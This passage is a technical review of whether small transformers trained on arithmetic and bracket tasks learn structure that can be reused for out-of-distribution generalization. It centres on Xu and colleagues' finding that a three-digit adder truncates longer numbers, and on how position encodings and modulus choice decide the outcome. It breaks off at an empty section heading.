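# Whether Structure Learned by Small Transformers Can Be Reused for Robust Generalization

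## Background: representations, distribution shift and what reuse means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. To study what transformers learn, researchers often train very small ones from scratch on a task with exact answers, such as adding numbers or matching brackets, because they can then control every training example and check every output. These small models often make almost no mistakes on problems of the kind they trained on, including ones they never saw, and the numbers they compute internally form an orderly arrangement that fits the task. But they can fail every time on slightly different problems, such as sums of longer numbers. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, found this pattern in a model that adds three-digit numbers, and suggested that such models still hold information that could help them generalize better.

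Whether that suggestion is right depends on what the structure inside a failing model is. It may be most of a correct procedure with one part missing, in which case starting from it should save work. It may also be only an orderly arrangement of the training range, which would not help outside that range.

### How a small transformer adds two numbers

In the format that Xu and colleagues used, the sum 349 + 705 = 1054 becomes the string 0034900705450100. The format pads the two numbers to five digits each, pads the answer to six and writes it backwards, starting with the ones digit, and leaves out the plus and equals signs. Each character is a token, the unit in which the model reads and writes, and the vocabulary contains only the ten digits. The model is a decoder, which means it predicts each token from the tokens before it. To do the sum, it receives the first ten digits, predicts the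 next one, appends it to the string and repeats until it has written the six digits of the answer.

The model first turns tokens into vectors, or lists of numbers. Each digit has a learned vector, called its embedding, which has 48 entries in this model. A 7 has the same embedding in the hundreds place as in the units place, but its meaning differs, so the model also needs a position encoding. This encoding can be absolute, which numbers the places in the string, or relative, which gives the distance between two tokens.

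The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, three in this case, each with an attention step and a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies every position's vector by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position t gives to position s is

A(t, s) = softmax( q(t) · k(s) / √d ),

where d is the length of the query vector (16 here, since three heads share 48 entries) and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In a decoder, s runs only over positions up to t. The head adds the weighted average of the values, after one more learned matrix, to the vector at t. The table of weights A is the attention pattern. When the model predicts the first answer digit it stands at the tenth token, the 5 of 705, and it needs the 9 of 349, which is five places back. A head that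 puts nearly all its weight on that place supplies the 9. The feed-forward network works on each position separately and could then turn "a 9 and a 5" into "write 4 and carry 1".

Both steps add their result to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the vector after layer ℓ as

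h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This additive form is one reason to think that parts of a model might be worth extracting, since researchers can study each part's contribution separately. The vectors at any stage are the model's representations. A single linear layer, the readout, converts the last vector into ten scores, one per digit, and the model predicts the digit with the highest score. For the example, it should predict 4, 5, 0, 1, 0 and 0.

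Nobody programs these steps. Training adjusts the matrices and embeddings until the right next token gets a high probability, and a trained model may well compute the right digits in a different way from the one sketched here.

### Inside and outside the training range

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same range and kind of inputs as the training data, even if the model never saw that particular input. For a model trained on a sample of sums of three-digit numbers, 350 + 705 is ID whether or not it was in the sample. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a range or kind that training did not cover. For the same model, 1349 + 2705 is OOD. Length generalization means staying accurate on inputs longer than any in training. Inputs can also differ from the training data in other ways, such as having more deeply nested brackets at the same length or using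 some symbols far more often. A model may stay accurate under one of these changes but not another.

Most of the accuracy figures below for tasks with several output tokens use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. The string for 4054 is 450400, so a model that writes 450100 gets five of the six digits right but scores zero. A model can therefore have an exact-match score of zero even if it does much of the computation correctly. On tasks with only a few possible answers, accuracy can instead overstate what a model has learned, because guessing earns points. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, correct for this by rescaling accuracy a against the chance level b as (a − b)/(1 − b), so 75% on a yes-or-no task with a chance level of 50% becomes 50%.

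A model groks when its accuracy on held-out ID examples rises only long after it has memorized the training examples. Grokking is easy to confuse with OOD success, but the improvement is within the training range, so a model that has grokked three-digit addition can still fail on four digits.

### Present, used and reusable

Papers on the internals of small models often move quickly between three claims that need different evidence: that a model contains certain information, that it works in a certain way, and that we could build on how it works.

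Information is present if someone can read it from the representations. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a given fact, such as the thousands digit of the first number, from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that availability is not causal use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that the later layers of a network may be unable to use information that a probe can decode, and that a failed probe is poor evidence of absence, because a different probe might have succeeded. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers have taken good probe performance as evidence of anything from the quality of a representation to how the model does its task, and some of these interpretations are better supported than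 others.

A model uses a piece of information if changing that information changes the output in the predicted way. Researchers test this by intervening, which means altering an internal value while the model runs. Suppose a probe can read the thousands digit of 1349 from some layer. The researcher replaces the part of the vector that carries the digit with the corresponding part from a run on 2349. If the answer rises by 1000, the model uses the digit. If the answer doesn't change, the digit was present but unused, which is not surprising, since it was in the input and each layer only adds to what it receives. Researchers also use interventions to check a proposed circuit, a set of attention heads and neurons that together perform an identifiable computation. A standard example is the induction circuit, in which two heads in successive layers find an earlier occurrence of the current token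 and copy the token that followed it.

Here, a structure counts as reusable if starting from it makes it easier to get OOD inputs right. A model can depend on a structure that is not reusable in this sense. In the addition string, the model predicts the tens digit of the answer from the eleventh place, and the tens digit of the first number is seven places back. A head that always attends seven places back is useful, and an intervention would confirm that the model depends on it. But if the numbers are padded to eight digits instead of five, the same head attends to a digit of the wrong number. More generally, Barez and colleagues argue that a causally validated mechanism does not by itself bring reliable control, and that an intervention may fail to carry over to another model or setting. A structure can also be reusable even if the model has not used it. The existing readout may ignore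 information in the last vector that a new readout could use, though testing this requires controls to make sure the new readout is not computing the answer entirely by itself.

### Measuring the benefit of reuse

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) provide most of what is needed to quantify "lowers the cost". They fix a tolerated loss ε in advance and count the labelled examples that a predictor trained on a given representation needs to get below it. They call this number the ε sample complexity.

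The more common practice of comparing accuracy at one dataset size can mislead, as their example shows. The label is the parity (odd or even) of the sum of a hidden subset of d bits. One representation is a single bit that equals the label except for random errors, say 10% of the time. The other is the raw bits. The noisy bit gives 90% accuracy from the start and never improves, so it can't reach a target of 95%. The raw bits help little at first, but d linearly independent examples determine the hidden subset exactly, and from then on accuracy is perfect. Which representation scores higher therefore depends on the dataset size.

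The reuse benefit carries this idea over to OOD inputs. It is the number of new examples (or training steps) that a model saves by starting from learned parts instead of from a matched control, with the target accuracy fixed beforehand. With invented figures for a three-digit adder that has to reach 95% on five-digit sums:

- Examples needed: 2,000 from the learned parts, 8,000 from the matched control.
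- Reuse benefit: 8,000 − 2,000 = 6,000 examples.

The measured benefit of reuse depends on the control model, which should have the same architecture, size, new examples, training budget and care in tuning, and lack only the learned structure under test. A randomly initialized model is the obvious choice, but it may overstate the benefit, since weights from almost any training could be easier to continue from than fresh ones. If a model trained on addition needed 2,000 new examples and one trained for equally long on an unrelated task needed 2,500, the benefit due to knowing addition would be only 500 examples, however many a randomly initialized model needed. The benefit can also be negative, if undoing what the model learned before takes longer than learning the new task.

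In simple settings, reusing a learned representation can greatly reduce the data needed for a second task. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022), a network first trains on one function of d input variables, then refits only its output layer to a related function. If it pretrains on about d examples or fewer, it needs on the order of d³ examples of the second function to beat a trivial predictor. With d² or more pretraining examples, a small number that doesn't depend on d is enough. So the benefit appears only once pretraining has found the structure that the two functions share. The experiment changes the function but not the range of the inputs, so it is an easier case than generalizing to longer numbers or more deeply nested brackets.

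### The gap in current small models

The gap between ID and OOD accuracy persists with newer training recipes. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) gives a clear recent example, using models with about a million parameters that read strings of correctly nested brackets. In one task, the model must write out the opening brackets that lead down to the most deeply nested pair. When every training string had 32 pairs of brackets nested 16 deep, average accuracy over ten random starts was 99.8% on new strings of that kind, 34.9% on strings of other lengths, and 0.0% on strings of other depths. Accuracy on other lengths varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points across starts. It fell to 1.8% for models trained on strings of 128 pairs and reached 91.1% in one version of a companion task. Accuracy on other depths was at or near zero throughout.

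That zero may overstate the failure. The correct answer has as many brackets as the string is deep, so every training answer had exactly 16. A model that always wrote 16 brackets would score zero at every other depth, whatever else it had learned. When Valle and Reid trained on a spread of depths, accuracy on left-out depths was between 80.5% and 98.5% where the task was mainly to fill gaps in the range. Extrapolating to the greatest depths remained harder, with accuracy of 50.9%, which rose to 66.7% when the model was trained to write intermediate steps. Unfamiliar position numbers are unlikely to be the whole reason, because the training procedure inserted random gaps in the numbering to expose the models to large positions early.

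Results on other tasks are mixed. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers handle brackets of limited depth at every length up to 256 when trained at that length, so they have enough capacity for the task. But when training stopped at length 32, none of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding stayed accurate up to 256. Some of the same combinations did stay accurate up to 256 on majority, the task of deciding which of two symbols appears more often. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on lengths up to 51 kept much of their accuracy on majority at lengths up to 511, but fell close to chance at retrieving the item at a given position in a list.

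Models with the same ID score can generalize differently on the same task. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), four transformers of different sizes all scored 100% on inputs up to length 12. Three were near chance by length 50, while the largest, with about 166,000 parameters, was still perfect at length 1,000. A transformer in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also generalized beyond its training data. It trained only on problems that needed at most four reasoning steps and then solved every test problem, including those that needed up to eleven.

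*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that bears most directly on reuse. The models had to track a state through 15 to 25 updates, for example a counter that adds each input and wraps around at 3, so that state 2 plus input 2 gives 1. Models that had to give the final state directly failed to learn the task. Models that wrote down every intermediate state learned it and lost little or nothing on OOD inputs, which here means sequences of the same length with a skewed mix of symbols. The researchers then took the models that wrote down states and removed those states from training one at a time. Many of the resulting models answered in one step with over 95% ID accuracy, but far fewer of them also exceeded 95% on the skewed inputs. In the runs that the paper plots, OOD accuracy fell further as more steps were removed. Tsilivis and colleagues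 suspect that the network has to combine many additions into one operation and learns a version that is reliable only for the symbol mix it trained on.

This model starts from weights with a robust solution and reaches ID accuracy that direct training did not reach, but it loses much of the robustness in the process. It is not a clean case of reuse, since training on a random mixture of long and short answers, with no staged removal, could also produce models that answer directly. But it shows why the benefit has to be measured on OOD inputs, because the transfer would have looked like a success by ID accuracy alone.

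## What a three-digit adder does with four-digit numbers

Xu and colleagues trained an adder that scores close to 100% on new three-digit sums and 0% on longer ones. Its wrong answers on the longer sums are completely predictable because it drops the extra digits and correctly adds what is left. The team first reported this in 2023 and published a revised version in the 2024 proceedings of IJCAI, an AI conference.

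### Training and test results

The researchers trained one model to add and another to multiply. The multiplier is larger than the adder described above, with six layers, six heads per layer and 192-entry vectors. The adder trained on 10,000 of the million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, and the multiplier on 50,000. For each operation, the ID test used 10,000 other pairs from the same range, and the OOD test used 10,000 pairs of longer numbers.

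Both models quickly reached or came close to 100% accuracy on the training and ID test problems. Since the adder had seen only 1% of the possible sums, it can't have reached that score by memorizing answers. OOD accuracy stayed at zero throughout training, so stopping earlier wouldn't have helped.

The model's input for a four-digit problem is very similar to its input for a three-digit one. With padding, 349 + 705 becomes 0034900705 and 1349 + 2705 becomes 0134902705. The two strings are the same length, and the units, tens and hundreds digits are in the same places. The only change is a nonzero digit in two places that always held a 0 in training. This rules out two common explanations for failure on longer inputs, which are that the input uses position numbers absent from training and that the digits have moved away from the positions the attention heads attend to.

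### The rule behind the wrong answers

For 1349 + 2705, the model writes 1054 instead of 4054. That is the correct answer to 349 + 705. The multiplier does the same: for 3128 × 4256 it writes 32,768, which is 128 × 256. For addition, the rule is

f(a, b) = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000),

where a mod 1000 is the remainder after dividing a by 1000, in other words its last three digits. This differs from adding modulo 1000, which would turn 1054 into 54. The model keeps the 1 that carries over from the hundreds, because three-digit sums in training could go up to 1998.

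Xu and colleagues describe the rule in terms of equivalence classes. Two pairs of numbers belong to the same class if their first numbers end in the same three digits and their second numbers do too. Formally, the class of (a, b) is

[(a, b)] = {(x, y) : x ≡ a and y ≡ b (mod 1000)},

where ≡ means that two numbers leave the same remainder. So (1349, 2705), (8349, 705) and (349, 705) are all in one class. Among numbers below 10,000, each class has 100 members, because each of the two numbers can have any of ten digits in the thousands place. Exactly one member lies in the training range, and the model gives that member's answer to all 100. The published version of the study calls this equivalence generalization.

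The researchers checked the rule by running both models on all 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000. They report that the outputs matched the rule for every pair. They also state the rule for all natural numbers, though their format cannot represent numbers above 99,999.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues extended the check to nine digits in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) and derived the rule from a theory of when such models succeed. Their six-layer adder, trained to add four-digit numbers, got none of the longer sums right, but every answer they tested matched the same rule with 10,000 in place of 1,000.

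The models matched the rule less closely on multiplication. A model trained on three-digit products matched it on about 97% to 99% of longer ones. Another, trained on products of one- and two-digit numbers, scored 100% within its training range but matched the rule on 93% of three-digit products and only 78% of nine-digit ones. So unfamiliar digits can change a model's answer even when the model never needed them in training.

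### Probabilities and internal vectors

A model could give the wrong answer while still raising the probability of the right one slightly. To test for this, Xu and colleagues changed the thousands digit of one or both numbers in the sums 349 + 705 and 128 + 256, and compared the probabilities the model gave each of the ten digits at every position. The probabilities barely moved, and the most probable answer digits stayed the same. Going from 349 + 705 to 1349 + 2705 should change the fourth digit the model writes from 1 to 4, so if the model had used the new digits even weakly, some probability should have shifted towards the 4.

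The researchers then took the vector behind these probabilities, at the end of the input, for each pair on the four-digit grid. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and coloured each point by the units digit of the true sum. The colours were mixed together before training, became more separate as ID accuracy rose to 14% and then 51%, and each had its own region at 100%. In the first version of the study, the top four components accounted for 98.4% of the variance, and their pattern on the four-digit grid resembled the one on the three-digit grid.

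This is weaker evidence of reusable structure than it looks. The model predicts the units digit from the vector at the end of the input, and its linear readout can pick the right digit only if the vectors for different units digits are in different regions. Any model that gets the units digit right will therefore show some ordering by units digit. The correct units digit also doesn't depend on the thousands digits, so a perfect four-digit adder could produce much the same picture. The vector at the thirteenth token would be more informative, because the model predicts the thousands digit from it.

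Xu and colleagues also varied the encoding method and the choice of training data, and found equivalence generalization each time. The classes depend on the training data. For example, they note that the classes would need a new definition if the first number had three digits in training and the second had four. The model would then presumably keep three digits of the first number and four of the second. So the boundary at 1,000 comes from the range of the training data rather than from anything the model learned about numbers.

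The results also stayed the same as the researchers increased the size of the model, which made them more confident that the findings might extend to large language models. The follow-up by Xu and colleagues found consistent results across three model sizes and two dataset sizes. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) likewise reports that going from 25 million to 268 million parameters had only a small and inconsistent effect on how well models added longer numbers. But the same failure could have a different cause in larger models. Some models in that study also added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, given a suitable position encoding and long enough training examples, so not all transformers truncate longer numbers.

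### Scoring the answers digit by digit

The adder's exact-match score of zero hides how much of each answer is right, but the rule makes it possible to work this out without running the model. Write the two numbers as 1000A + a₀ and 1000B + b₀, where A and B are the thousands digits and a₀ and b₀ are the last three digits. Then

- the true sum is 1000(A + B) + a₀ + b₀
- the model's answer is a₀ + b₀.

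The rule's answer is 1000(A + B) less than the true sum, where A and B are the thousands digits of the two numbers. Both digits are nonzero, so the exact-match score is always zero. The last three digits are always right, because the difference is a whole number of thousands. The thousands digit is right only when A + B = 10, which happens for 9 of the 81 possible pairs (1 and 9, 2 and 8, and so on). The true sum is then at least 10,000, and the model leaves out the leading 1. For example, the rule gives 1054 for 4349 + 6705, while the true sum is 11,054.

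If both numbers are random four-digit numbers, the rule implies the following accuracy for each of the six places in the answer:

| Place in the answer | What the model writes | When it is right | Share of sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units, tens, hundreds | The correct digits | Always | 100% |
| Thousands | The carry from the hundreds, 0 or 1 | A + B = 10 | 11% |
| Ten-thousands | 0 | The true sum is below 10,000 | 40% |
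| Hundred-thousands | 0 | Always | 100% |

On average, about 4.5 of the six digits, or 75%, are right. If only one of the numbers has a fourth digit, as in 1349 + 705, the thousands digit is always wrong, because A + B is then between 1 and 9.

Measured accuracies fit this pattern. In the follow-up, models trained on four- or five-digit sums were tested on a mixture of sums with up to nine digits. They got close to 100% on each of the lowest four or five digits, but accuracy fell sharply at the next digit and was near zero for the seventh to ninth.

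The last three digits of a product survive for the same reason. Multiplying out gives

(1000A + a₀)(1000B + b₀) = 1,000,000AB + 1000(Ab₀ + Ba₀) + a₀b₀.

The first two terms are multiples of 1,000, so they can't affect the last three digits, and the model's answer a₀b₀ gets those right. In the example, the true product is 13,312,768 and the model's answer is 32,768. The thousands digit also happens to match, because 3 × 256 + 4 × 128 = 1280 ends in 0.

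Most of the 75% comes from digits the model can get right without learning to add four-digit numbers. One of the six digits is always 0, and the last three depend only on the last three digits of the two numbers, which is the problem the model trained on. The score does show a limited kind of robustness, because the unfamiliar digits don't disrupt this part of the calculation. The looser results for multiplication show that they could have.

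### Whether the model holds useful information

In the conclusion of the first version, Xu and colleagues write that these models "hold valuable information for improved generalization". They suggest improving how the learned representations extend to new inputs and reducing the systematic errors. They also hope that understanding the structure will lead to more reliable solutions than the existing methods they call workarounds, such as changing the position encoding or fine-tuning on longer examples. In the abstract of the published version, they claim only to offer insights into potential avenues for improvement.

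The claim has some merit. A model that learns to add from 1% of the possible sums has learned some kind of procedure, which still works on the lower digits of a longer number. The missing part, 1000(A + B), is also simple, since A + B is itself a small addition problem.

But the rule for long numbers adds little evidence that the model learned a procedure for adding. A lookup table that stored the answers to all million three-digit sums could look them up using the last three digits of each number. It would match the rule on the whole grid and make the same systematic OOD errors, without containing any procedure for adding. The evidence that the model learned one comes from its ID accuracy on sums it had never seen.

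Predictable errors are also easy to correct from outside, but the correction doesn't use the model's internal structure. To add 1349 and 2705, we could use the model to compute 1 + 2 and 349 + 705, then combine the answers as 3000 + 1054 = 4054. This would work with any accurate three-digit adder, including the lookup table. It also requires a person or program to supply the place-value rules that the model lacks.

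A correction couldn't use the model's answer alone, because all 100 pairs in a class get the same answer. It would have to use the input or the internal vectors. Xu and colleagues describe the stability of the representation when the thousands digit changes as resilience to perturbations, but this stability counts against the claim. The thousands digit is part of the addition problem, and the less a vector changes with that digit, the less a new readout could recover about it from that vector. The digit might still be present in the 1.6% of variance outside the top four components, or in the vectors at other positions, but neither the probabilities nor the principal components show whether it is.

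### A digit that was always zero

There is a simpler explanation for the rule, which is that nothing in training taught the model to read the thousands place. In every training string, both thousands digits were 0. Any function of the form

a₀ + b₀ + Δ(A, B, a₀, b₀)

fits the training data perfectly, as long as Δ is zero when A and B are both zero. For correct addition, Δ is 1000(A + B), and for the model's rule it is always zero. No number of additional three-digit examples would favour one over the other.

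The model also had no practice writing a thousands digit from 2 to 9, because the sum of two three-digit numbers has a 0 or 1 in that place. Even if it had somehow read the 1 and the 2 in 1349 + 2705, training would have made it less likely to write the correct 4. The training objective wouldn't have helped either. The format matches that of Hugging Face's *adder.py*, a copy of the example program for minGPT, the small open-source transformer that the study used. That program counts only errors in the answer digits. If a model also had to predict the input digits, it would just learn that their thousands digit is 0.

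Xu and colleagues similarly write that if the highest digit is always a padded zero, training guarantees only that the model learns to add the lower digits, and that this may explain why it fails on longer numbers. They don't doubt that the structure is useful because of this, but it does weaken that claim, since a model can ignore a digit without having learned anything about how that digit relates to the others.

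The training data doesn't force the model to ignore the digit, however. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study what happens when one input never varies in training. Suppose each input is +1 or −1, the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, and x₁ is always 1 in training. The simpler function x₂ + x₃x₄ fits the training data just as well without using x₁. They prove that some simple kinds of network tend to learn the function with the lowest-degree terms, which leaves out the fixed input, and they find the same tendency in experiments with transformers. Their main transformer experiments use models without a decoder's left-to-right restriction, so the results support the explanation for the adder only by analogy.

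Other experiments found exceptions to this tendency. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a decoder had to decide whether all of 20 bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, but the model still answered correctly every time when the only 0 in a test input was among those five. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) tested transformers on inputs with more than two possible values. In one experiment the model ignored the fixed input, but in another it consistently learned a function of degree four, although a linear one would also have fitted.

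The 20-bit task suggests when a model might use a place that never varied in training. According to the study, a single attention layer can search for a 0 anywhere in the string, and leaving out the last five places would only complicate the search. All the bits play the same role, so what the model learns from the first 15 also works for the rest. In an addition problem, however, a digit's contribution depends on its place, so a model can extend what it knows about the hundreds to the thousands only if it handles the two places in the same way.

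The rule doesn't show whether the adder has one procedure for adding a column of digits, which it applies to the units, tens and hundreds but not to the thousands, or three separate procedures, one for each place. Both would produce the same answers on the whole grid, but the single procedure would be much more useful, since the model would only need to learn to apply it to one more column and output the result. With three separate procedures, the model would have to learn a fourth almost from scratch, though it could perhaps reuse what it had learned about the digits themselves.

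The follow-up by Xu and colleagues provides weak evidence for separate procedures. They tracked how well their models learned each digit of the answer during training and found almost no correlation between digits. They take this to mean that a transformer can handle different digits independently. A shared procedure would be more likely to improve several digits at once. But learning curves are indirect evidence about how a finished model works, and these came from larger models trained on longer sums.

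The experiments on the original adder show that its errors are systematic, but they don't test whether reusing its learned structure can raise out-of-distribution accuracy. That test would require training the adder further on sums with nonzero thousands digits.

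## Why position encodings and the number base decide the outcome

The three-digit adder truncates longer numbers, which makes its answers to ordinary sums wrong but does no harm on some other tasks. In a 2024 follow-up, revised in 2025, Xu and colleagues set out a theory of which tasks truncation harms. In their theory, the outcome depends on whether the position encoding lets a model apply the same digit rule at every place, and on whether the task needs the high digits.

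The theory covers models trained on pairs of numbers in which the longer number has exactly n digits. If n is 4, then 1234 + 567 is in-distribution. Pairs in which both numbers are shorter, such as 120 + 235, form the downward OOD domain. Pairs in which at least one number is longer, such as 12,035 + 235, form the upward OOD domain. The theory predicts success downward in every case below, given suitable training data. Upward, it depends on the task and the encoding:

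| Task | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Fails | Succeeds, with rare errors |
| Multiplication | Fails | Fails |
| Addition or multiplication modulo 100 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Addition or multiplication modulo 101 | Fails | Fails |

### Addition with absolute positions

Every column of a sum follows the same rule. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in place i, counting from the units, and let kᵢ₋₁ be the carry from the place below. The answer digit is

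cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + kᵢ₋₁) mod 10,

and the new carry kᵢ is 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + kᵢ₋₁ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues sketch a proof that takes the answer place by place. At places 1 to n, the training data contain every combination of digits and carries. By the universal approximation theorem, a transformer with trainable position encodings can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so they conclude that the model learns the rule at these places. At place n + 1, as in the original adder's thousands place, the training answer is always a carry of 0 or 1, and at all higher places it is always 0. The trained model therefore gives probability only to 0 and 1 at place n + 1, even when a longer sum needs another digit. It computes (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ), which is the original adder's rule with 10ⁿ in place of 1000.

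Even generalization to shorter sums depends on the training data. If both leading digits were always 6 or more in training, the top place would always carry, and the model would learn to write a 1 at place n + 1 for every sum, including short ones. Under a milder restriction, where both numbers always had four digits in training, accuracy on three-digit sums was only 72.6%. A model trained on pairs with at least one four-digit number got 100% of shorter sums right.

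### Addition with relative positions

With a relative encoding, what the model learns about the hundreds also applies to the thousands, as long as matching digits are always the same distance apart. Xu and colleagues conclude that such a model, trained on n digits, can add longer numbers with a failure probability below 1/10ⁿ⁻¹.

The exception comes from long carries. Suppose n is 3. A rule learned from three-digit numbers can draw on at most three columns, the current one and the two to its right. That is usually enough. In 1349 + 2705, the hundreds add up to 10 and produce a carry whatever the lower digits are, so the thousands digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. But a column that adds up to exactly 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. Compare these two sums:

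- 1349 + 2655 = 4004
- 1340 + 2655 = 3995

The thousands, hundreds and tens columns are identical, but the thousands digit of the answer differs because the carry starts in the units. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the probability is 1/10 for a random column and 1/10ⁿ⁻¹ for n − 1 columns in a row. Here that is 1 in 100, and a guess at the carry would still sometimes be right.

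A decoder that writes its answer backwards can avoid even these errors, because it can also read the digits it has already written. In the first sum it has just written a 0 for the column 3 + 6, so a carry must have come in and another must go out. In the second it has written a 9, so there was no carry. The decoder can work out the carry from the previous column and its answer digit, however many columns the carry has passed through.

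Xu and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence for this theorem, which they did not test themselves. In one, *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used an encoding called abacus, which marks each digit's place within its number. A 16-layer decoder trained with this encoding on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers.

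The other study, *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023), fits less well. It trained encoders, which produce all the answer digits at once, on numbers of up to five digits. With absolute position encodings, the best model got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the 10-digit ones. With relative position encodings, the best accuracy was 99.9% at 10 digits and 98.3% at 15, but 21.3% at 20.

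The theorem allows far fewer errors than that. A 20-digit sum has 16 answer places above the fifth, and the chance of failure at each should be below 1 in 10,000, so at most 0.16% of sums should go wrong. In a model that got 57% of 20-digit sums right, almost all the failures had at least three carries, including two in a row, but longer runs of carries made no further difference. Something other than the limited window must have caused most of these errors.

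The same experiments give evidence on whether a model learns one addition procedure for all columns or a separate one for each. In the relative-position models, accuracy on all the middle digits of the answer rose together during training, while the absolute-position models seemed to learn each place independently. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that the relative-position models may learn a single algorithm. They also tested addition without carries, where 99 and 35 give 24. Relative-position models still succeeded on longer numbers where absolute-position models failed, so handling carries can't be the main advantage of relative positions.

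Relative positions help only if the task follows the same rule at every digit place. In a product, the digit at place k depends on the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k + 1, plus a carry. The number of terms grows with k, so the model can't reuse a rule with fixed distances. When Jelassi and colleagues trained relative-position models to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three, accuracy was close to 100% on those lengths and zero once the first number had six digits.

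Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, derive a similar pattern for a single attention head that uses only positions. The head generalizes to longer inputs with relative encodings if the task has a fixed distance, and with absolute encodings if it has a fixed position. Neither encoding works if the distance grows with the input. The paper's main theorem does not cover addition, because the answer depends on the tokens' identities as well as their positions.

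Distances can also change even when input length does not. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept inputs at 256 tokens and varied only the delay before the model had to copy a string. After training on delays of 15 to 25, models with no position encoding generally did better at other delays than models with RoPE or ALiBi, two common relative encodings.

### Modulo 100 and modulo 101

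Xu and colleagues try to explain why models extend arithmetic modulo 100 to longer numbers but not arithmetic modulo 101, a finding they attribute to Jelassi and colleagues. That description is wrong for addition, because the models of Jelassi and colleagues never learned addition modulo 101, even on five-digit numbers. They did learn multiplication modulo 101, but failed on longer inputs. Xu and colleagues trained models that do learn addition modulo 101, so their own experiments are the better test of whether it extends to longer numbers.

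A model trained on four-digit numbers might be given 11,234 + 15,678, which equals 26,912. If it drops the leading digit of each number, it computes 1,234 + 5,678 = 6,912 instead.

- Modulo 100, both 26,912 and 6912 leave 12, so the answer is right.
- Modulo 101, 26,912 leaves 46 and 6912 leaves 44, so the answer is wrong.

Truncation removed 20,000, which is a multiple of 100 but leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 101. In general, truncation removes a multiple of 10ⁿ, which never changes the remainder mod p if p divides 10ⁿ.

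The same reasoning gives the accuracy for every other modulus below 10ⁿ. Write the two numbers as 10ⁿA + a₀ and 10ⁿB + b₀. The truncated answer is right exactly when p divides 10ⁿ(A + B), which means that A + B must be a multiple of

p′ = p / gcd(p, 10ⁿ),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. About one sum in p′ meets this condition, so

accuracy ≈ 1/p′ = gcd(p, 10ⁿ)/p.

The test numbers must also be long enough for A + B to reach p′. This requires a length of m ≥ n + log₁₀(p′/2 + 1) digits, and below that the predicted accuracy is zero. With p = 101 and n = 4, p′ is 101. For five-digit numbers, A + B is at most 18, so no answer can be right. For six-digit numbers, A + B can reach 198, and about 1% of answers should be right by coincidence.

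Xu and colleagues compared the formula with six-layer models that had learned absolute positions and had trained on four-digit numbers:

| Modulus | p′ | Predicted for long numbers | Measured, 5 digits | Measured, 6 digits | Measured, 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| 200 | 1 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 93.5% |
| 150 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.7% |
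| 51 | 51 | 1.96% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 101 | 101 | 0.99% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 151 | 151 | 0.66% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 201 | 201 | 0.50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The formula fits the failing moduli closely. It even predicts that accuracy modulo 201 stays at zero for six-digit numbers and becomes positive only at seven digits. The result for 150 is the most striking because random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

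The fit is worse for 50 and 200, two of the moduli where accuracy should be perfect. The extra digits can't change the correct answer, but they still affect the model's output. Jelassi and colleagues found a larger decline on longer numbers. Their absolute-position model for addition modulo 100, trained on numbers of up to five digits, fell from 99.5% accuracy at six digits to 21.3% at 20.

### The same truncation, right or wrong

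The models for modulo 100 and modulo 101 both ignore every digit above the fourth, yet on nine-digit numbers the modulo 100 model scores 100% and the modulo 101 model scores 1%. The original adder gets no four-digit sums right, but it would get all of them right if we graded the same answers modulo 1000.

OOD accuracy depends on whether the model's invariances, the input changes that leave its output the same, match those of the task. The adder's output is invariant to changes in the thousands digits. So is the correct answer modulo 1000, but the ordinary sum is not. We therefore can't determine OOD accuracy from the model's internal structure alone. A structure's value for reuse also depends on the new task. The modulo-100 model needs no new examples to handle longer numbers, but the modulo-101 model would have to start using digits that it now ignores.

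### Gaps in the proofs

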